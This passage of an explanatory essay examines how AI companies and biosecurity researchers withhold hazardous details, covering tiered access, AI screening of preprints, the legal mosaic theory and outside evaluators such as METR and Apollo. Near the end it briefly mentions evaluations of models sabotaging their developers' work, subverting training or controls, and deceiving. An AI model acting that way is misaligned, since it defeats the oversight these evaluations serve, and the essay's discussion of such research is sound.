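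The register would be worth stealing because it would show what publishers were holding back. If twenty people could read it and each had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the yearly chance of a leak would be about 18%. Less detailed entries would make a leak less harmful, but the registrar would be more likely to miss a dangerous combination.

Cryptography could help a little, because some methods let two organizations find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. If one organization has task scores and the other has a key, comparing those facts would find no match, but comparing the names of the tests would show that the organizations should talk.

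It isn't obvious who should run the register. Governments have experience with secrets, but one expert Atanda and colleagues consulted warned that once a government has information, its spread is very hard to control, even if it is meant only for people who need it.

### Leaving the details with a trusted body

Restricted access lets a publisher release a result to everyone but share the sensitive details only with people who have a good reason to see them. The board's similar plan for the bird flu papers failed partly because, as board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp, no agency was willing to distribute the details.

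In October 2025, *Science* published a protein-design study, led by Microsoft researchers, with an arrangement that solves this problem. The journal had rejected the first submission because its description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The researchers had also consulted government agencies and biosecurity organizations, some of which urged full transparency and others restraint.

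They decided to give the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how access works. Researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to critical software, and approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. IBBIS can release material to everyone when the risk subsides, and another trusted organization can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for this permanently.

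Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. This case combines all three decisions in the board's 2007 tool, since the researchers also delayed publication until protective measures were widely used.

A body like IBBIS is better placed than an ordinary publisher to judge combinations, because it can record who has received what. It could follow the Chinese Wall rule from computer security and refuse a researcher one file because she already has another. Microsoft's description of the arrangement includes no such rule. Even with that rule, two approved researchers could pool what they knew, and each paper they published using the restricted material would be a new disclosure that somebody should review.

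The arrangement also depends on trust in the gatekeeper, IBBIS. Its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, is a coauthor of the study, according to a Microsoft podcast. She was well qualified for the work, and there is no sign that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly. Still, a critic who wants to check the study has to apply to an organization that holds an endowment from Microsoft and employs one of the study's authors. A committee with some members from outside both organizations would be easier for that critic to trust.

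The committee may also shut out good researchers it has never heard of. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published in January 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, recommends matching restrictions to each tool's risk and balancing security against fair access.

Slow or narrow access can also reduce safety. Lewis and colleagues describe a team that reported a new type of toxin in 2013 and withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed. Withholding the sequence severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their findings contradicted the team's about how different the toxin was from known types and whether existing treatments worked. Wider access might have let other laboratories correct the mistake sooner.

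For the invented evaluation report, the company could leave the full key with a trusted body and publish only the two broad groups of tasks. A skeptical scientist could then apply to see the key and check whether the tasks represented the stages the company claimed.

### Can AI systems help with the review?

A joint review takes a lot of reading, which is a good reason to try AI. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated screen on 52,713 biology preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword filter kept 2,361 of them, or 4.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then read the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent and scored each preprint from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It did this three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The screen flagged the 232 preprints that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

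That is 23.2% of the preprints the model read, but perhaps only 1% of the whole collection, if the other preprints that passed the filter were similar. The two reviews Holtcamp describes flagged 1.6% and 2.9%, so the workload might be similar, though the documents and criteria differed.

The model's scores separated biology with some security relevance from other research. A random sample of preprints that the keyword filter had rejected scored close to zero on average, as did a sample of preprints mostly from outside biology. But these results don't show that the scores can separate dangerous research from research that merely mentions dangerous subjects. Sharma and colleagues did not have human experts check the scores on a large scale, and they describe the scores as algorithmic consensus rather than definitive judgments of risk.

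The model was also not very consistent across its three runs. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, depending on the criterion. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, and eight reached 0.67. These figures measure only agreement between runs of the same model. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same 1,000 preprints an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 for GPT-4.1. A fixed cutoff would therefore flag very different numbers of papers depending on which model a publisher used. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

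The screen also scored each abstract separately, so it couldn't detect a mosaic effect. A thousand abstracts form 499,500 pairs. A model could read them all, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless pairs, people would have to check about 5,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 800 hours.

A company checking its own draft has a much easier task. Pairing each of five new disclosures with each of 200 earlier ones gives 1,000 pairs, and the same error rate would produce about ten false alarms, which someone could check in an afternoon.

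A model can also stand in for the expert reader. Reviewers would write down the questions they don't want readers to be able to answer, such as which stage beginners fail at. They would test the model on those questions, first with only the public baseline and then with the draft added. If the answers improved, the draft had revealed something beyond the baseline. Reviewers could then remove one disclosure at a time to find out which ones were responsible.

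This is closer to a measurement than a score from 0 to 10 is, but it is better at revealing a hazard than at ruling one out. In Esvelt's test, a model connected the public facts well only when the person questioning it already knew the answer, so a model that fails to make a connection for a reviewer might make it for someone more persistent. A later model might also make it without help.

### When the review becomes the hazard

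Reviewers have to put the disclosed details together to judge what they reveal. The finished worksheet records the sensitive facts, how they fit together and which ones the organization thinks are dangerous, so it would be more useful to an attacker than any of the documents under review.

Automated screening has the same problem on a larger scale, because a list of the 232 flagged preprints, ranked by score, would be the kind of reading list that the Energy Department redacted from the Nth Country report.

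It is better to let a very small number of people see all the material than to divide it among several reviewers. Dividing it would make a leak less harmful, but then nobody could judge what the details reveal together, which is the purpose of the review. The reviewers can use an AI model that runs on the organization's own computers, so that no outside company stores the drafts. They can ask the model which two items are worrying together and how worrying they are, without having it write out the dangerous conclusion.

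The permanent record can be much shorter than the worksheet. For the invented report, it might be a note that the company withheld the key to the tasks and that staff should check with a named person before describing the tests to anyone. A thief could still learn from this note what to look for, so it needs the same protection as the key. Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions consider publishing anonymous case summaries or overall statistics about their reviews. Other publishers could then learn from the decisions, provided that a summary of an unusual case doesn't reveal which report it concerns.

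Planning disclosure early avoids some of these difficulties. Lewis and colleagues recommend deciding how to handle hazardous information before it exists, where possible, partly because a public argument about whether to release something also draws attention to it. A company could decide while designing its test to report results only for knowledge and practical skill, then write its appendix and press material to match. It would then have no detailed table to withhold and wouldn't need a memo explaining the omission.

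## When does the mosaic argument justify vagueness, and who can check it?

A company can use internal notes to explain to its staff why a report omits a detail, but outsiders see only that the detail is missing. If they ask why, the company can reply that the detail might combine with others to create a hazard, which they can't easily check without the detail itself. Government agencies have made the same argument in American courts since the 1970s, and legal scholars have studied what happens when judges accept it.

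### A true theory that fits everything

Lawyers call the government's argument the "mosaic theory". In 2005 David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published a detailed study of the theory in Freedom of Information Act cases. According to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he considered the theory "essentially valid" but found that agencies had applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable, overbroad and open to abuse.

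A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. In a typical mosaic claim, an official says that an unknown adversary might combine a document with other unknown facts to do some unknown harm. Pozen told WNYC Studios in a 2005 radio interview that such a claim is nearly impossible to rebut, and that the reasoning could extend to "pretty much anything".

He was right in a fairly strict sense. Suppose the security firm with two vans has a note that reads, "If the town library closes at six today, the cash is in van 0, and if it closes at seven, the cash is in van 1." As with the two clerks' notes, a thief can't work out which van to rob from the note or the closing time alone. The note makes the library's closing time half of a secret, and somebody could write a similar note about any other fact.

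Any fact might become harmful when combined with others, so that possibility alone is no reason to withhold a particular fact. The claimant also has to say that the other pieces exist, that a hostile reader could get them, and that the combined result would help that reader, and any of these claims could be false.

Pozen's worst example of overbreadth was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, a case about closing deportation hearings to the press and public. The government argued that scraps of information from the hearings could add up to a threat. It closed every hearing in a "special interest" category instead of considering what each one might reveal. The court accepted this and wrote that it couldn't see the mosaic. Pozen found this strange, because he saw no reason why a court should be less able to see it than anyone else.

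By Pozen's count, requesters had defeated a mosaic claim in only one Freedom of Information Act case. In that case, a reporter named Gerstein wanted summary statistics on the FBI's use of warrants that let agents search a place without telling the target straight away. The government argued that adversaries could study the pattern and adapt. The court did its own analysis, found the argument too weak, and ordered the statistics released. Pozen thought other judges should follow this example and defer to plausible arguments without giving up their own review.

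In *The Mosaic Theory*, the civil liberties lawyer Jaffer (2010) distinguished the theory as a description from its use as an argument. Hardly anyone disputes the description, but using the theory to justify withholding information, silencing people or collecting data about them is controversial.

The same distinction applies to AI and biology. Naming an actor and a stage together narrows a search more than naming either alone. But whether a company should leave out the stage also depends on how many hostile readers could act on the narrower search and what defenders would lose without that detail.

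### How often do judges ask for more?

Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, tested whether judges demand a real explanation from the government. She examined 106 rulings on whether agencies could withhold records as classified, all issued after President Obama's order of December 2009. She scored each of the government's written explanations from 0 to 3 without looking at who had won. Boilerplate, such as a bare statement that the official expected damage to national security, earned a 0. A 3 required a concrete harm and an account of how releasing the records would cause it. Ten students scored a random set of explanations, and their average scores matched hers.

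| Quality of the explanation | Rulings | Court upheld secrecy | Court postponed or asked for more | Court rejected secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85%) | 4 | 2 |

Perlin concluded that courts largely rubber-stamp these claims. The top row supports her fairly well, because a judge who receives an inadequate explanation can ask for a better one. Her finding that the quality of the explanation made no significant difference is weaker evidence. The best explanations succeeded 9 percentage points more often than the worst, but with so few cases, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 points in favor of the worst to 30 points in favor of the best. The rulings also cover every kind of classification claim, including many unrelated to mosaics,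 and some of the records may well have deserved secrecy.

Changing the rules may not stop courts from relying on the mosaic theory. Perlin notes that they have continued to do so even though the 2009 order dropped the older wording about context.

### Why should anyone believe an omission?

An AI company is under less pressure to explain itself than a government agency because it usually doesn't have to satisfy a judge. Critics can make a strong case that this lets companies make self-serving claims without showing their evidence. A warning that a model could help terrorists makes the model sound powerful and may encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A reassuring statement makes it easier to release the model. Publishing the evidence for either claim could embarrass the company, perhaps because the test had only twelve participants or an unrealistic task. Withholding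 it as hazardous would hide these weaknesses along with any dangerous details.

Campaigners for stricter rules face the same temptation, because they can describe an alarming result and withhold the details a skeptic would need. The claim is then too vague to test, and nobody can test the reason for its vagueness either. Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, made a similar complaint about officials, telling Defense Media Network that the mosaic theory is so ambiguous that the government can use it to justify secrecy.

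The best reply is that an honest explanation can give away the secret. Suppose a visitor asks why a museum won't publish its guards' lunch hours. The reason is that the lunch hours and the delivery timetable together show that nobody watches the back door on Tuesdays. The museum can't explain this to the visitor without also revealing it to thieves.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI is speeding up AI research, is a real example of this problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. METR wrote that some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

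But many explanations can leave the secret out. In Perlin's example of a top-scoring explanation, an official says that a document discusses moving a captured fighter into the custody of an unnamed ally. The official adds that releasing the document would endanger the prisoner, disrupt the transfer and damage relations with the ally. A judge can assess that argument without knowing the ally's name.

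Perlin gave 39% of the explanations her top score, so agencies can often manage this. The figure somewhat overstates what they can say in public, because she scored an agency generously if it had also given the judge a classified explanation.

### What can a claimant say about an omission?

Critics are right to want reasons, and companies are right that some reasons are hazardous. A claimant can still say a good deal about an omission without revealing its content. Take the invented company that published scores on four numbered tasks but kept back the key showing which stage of an attack each task stood for. It could add this notice:

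> We have left out which stage each task represents because, combined with the task scores, that information would reveal a link that neither reveals alone. An independent biosecurity institute has read the full version and will publish its opinion of our decision. The rest of our results are in the appendix. We will reconsider this omission by December 2027.

The notice meets five conditions:

1. Name the element withheld.
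2. State the kind of combination feared.
3. Show the full version to an independent reader.
4. Release whatever is separable.
5. Set a date for reconsideration.

Naming the missing element of a threat claim usually reveals very little, because any reader can already see which of the four elements is missing, but it lets outsiders ask about that element. Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) distinguishes deep secrets, which outsiders don't know exist, from shallow ones, which they know about in part. As Unredacted (2010), a blog about government secrecy, points out, people can hardly request information they don't know exists.

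The condition fails when the existence of a finding is itself secret. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that they have certain records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA financed to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. This exception is easy to abuse. Perlin notes that a court accepted the CIA's refusal even though the press had already described the agency's role at length.

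An AI company that discovered an unsuspected type of danger might have a good reason for such a refusal, because naming even the broad category could help others find it. Pozen proposes disclosing deep secrets in general terms and letting other branches of government oversee them. A company could similarly publish the number of findings it withheld each year and show each one to an independent reader.

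Stating the kind of combination works well for links and totals. For example, the museum could say that the lunch hours, combined with another timetable, would reveal a gap in its security. A thief would learn something from that, but much less than from the full answer.

Giving the reason for withholding information works badly when the reason is completeness or official evaluation. A company that withholds a list "because the list is complete" has confirmed that it is complete. The solution is a standing rule never to say whether any list is complete, because refusing only when a list is complete would also reveal the answer. The disadvantage is that the company can't tell readers whether harmless lists are complete either.

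**Showing the full version to an independent reader** who won't publish it is the most direct way for a company to explain why it withheld a detail without revealing that detail publicly. The reader can also test the mosaic claim by giving trusted specialists the public material and the withheld detail, then seeing whether they reach the feared conclusion. If they don't, or if a second group reaches it without the detail, the company's reason for withholding it was wrong.

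Perlin describes a case that shows what such a reader can find. In 1981 *The Washington Post* requested Defense Department records on the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The dispute covered 2,000 documents, and the court took the rare step of appointing a special master to examine a sample. Seven years into the case, his questions led the department to release many records, including the text of an Associated Press news report. The department's descriptions had not revealed that it was withholding published news.

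**Releasing whatever is separable** can let readers calculate what was withheld. Suppose a company publishes an average score of 55% on four tasks and the scores for three of them, which are 80%, 75% and 35%. The four scores must add up to 220, so the withheld one is 30%. As in any joint review, the company has to check what the released parts reveal together, and it might have to withhold the average as well.

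**Setting a date for reconsideration** reveals little if the company uses a regular interval, such as a year, but a date tied to the repair of a particular weakness would tell hostile users how long they have to exploit it. At the review, the company could publish the detail if others already have, or withhold it for another year if better AI models have made it more useful to an attacker.

Perlin also proposes that agencies report a probability with their claims of harm. A company could estimate, for example, an 80% chance that specialists given the withheld detail would reach the feared conclusion. If independent readers tested fifty such estimates and confirmed only ten, they would have a record of the company's exaggeration, which they could not build from statements that a detail "could" be dangerous.

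### Who reads the full version now?

AI companies have recently begun to give outsiders much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that the company can't make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, now have employee-like access.

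Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. A report by Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Six researchers have access, and they receive company laptops and office space.

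These terms satisfy several of the conditions for a justified omission. METR had already done similar work under other arrangements. In March, METR (2026) judged the redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model deliberately undermines its developer's work. It considered, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether the stated reasons were good. For the November assessment, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, which was a broader right than it had under the October terms.

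An outside reader can also notice when vague public wording gives the wrong impression. Brinsa gives an example in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

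Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough to check Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

An evaluator's approval is weaker evidence that an omission is justified when the evaluator isn't independent. Suppose half of all omissions are justified, and an evaluator approves 90% of the justified ones and 20% of the rest. An approved omission then has an 82% chance of being justified. If friendship or dependence leads the evaluator to approve 70% of the unjustified ones, that chance falls to 56%, close to the 50% chance with no evaluator. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that METR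 doesn't approve everything, but nobody has measured its error rate.

Secrets can also leak through any outside reader. In February METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. The strictest limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names. In August METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key in March for using public models and had tried to reach internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

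OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is easier to justify than an open-ended redaction, because outsiders can see whether it ends on time.

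OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team of six may publicly describe the limits on its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo had said OpenAI's restrictions might prevent a definite finding. Readers will therefore know that an inconclusive report may result from limited access.

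Biology is mostly missing from this work. Apollo is spending four months examining whether models try to subvert their own training or their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI's announcement also covers safeguards, which could include filters on biological questions, but it doesn't single out biology. METR's reviews of Anthropic have focused on sabotage and automated research.

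Anthropic also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as an evaluator, which is the clearest link to biology. However, Anthropic gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. Outside checks therefore seem weaker for biology, where companies have the best reasons to withhold details, than for sabotage or automated research.

A government institute could fill this gap, and Britain's institute already runs its own biology tests. But such testing can depend on the company's consent. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

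### The cost of too much vagueness

A policy based on an untestable claim is hard to test. Suppose a legislature requires extra safeguards for models that "significantly help" with biological weapons, and a company reports that its model does so but doesn't specify whom it helps, at what stage, or compared with what. Legislators can't tell whether the safeguards address the problem. If the company announces a year later that its next model is safe, they can't tell whether the new model is safer or the company changed its test.

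Vagueness can also misdirect defense. Suppose an AI system raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 5% by helping at one of four stages, and a government can block that help at only one stage. If it knows the stage, it can bring the chance back to 1%. If it has to guess, it will be right one time in four, and the chance will average 4% (0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 5%). These numbers are invented, but vagueness causes this kind of loss whenever defenders can't protect everything at once.

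The company could avoid most of this loss by telling the government privately when the defenders are few and known, such as a health ministry and a handful of suppliers. This fails if the defenders are scattered, like the dairies and state officials in the milk dispute, or if the company doesn't know who could help.

Lost trust is harder to measure. Perlin argues that when courts accept secrecy claims without real scrutiny, civil liberties advocates and the wider public come to distrust the government. Threat claims could have the same effect. If companies and campaigners issue many warnings that nobody can check, people may reasonably stop responding to them, even when one is true and urgent.

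Vagueness is justified despite these drawbacks when the missing detail is new, a capable adversary could combine it with material he can get, and the defenders who need it can learn it another way. The stage at which beginners fail when using a new model could meet these conditions. Refusing to say whether a claim is about beginners or experts rarely does, since the company's published threshold often already specifies which.
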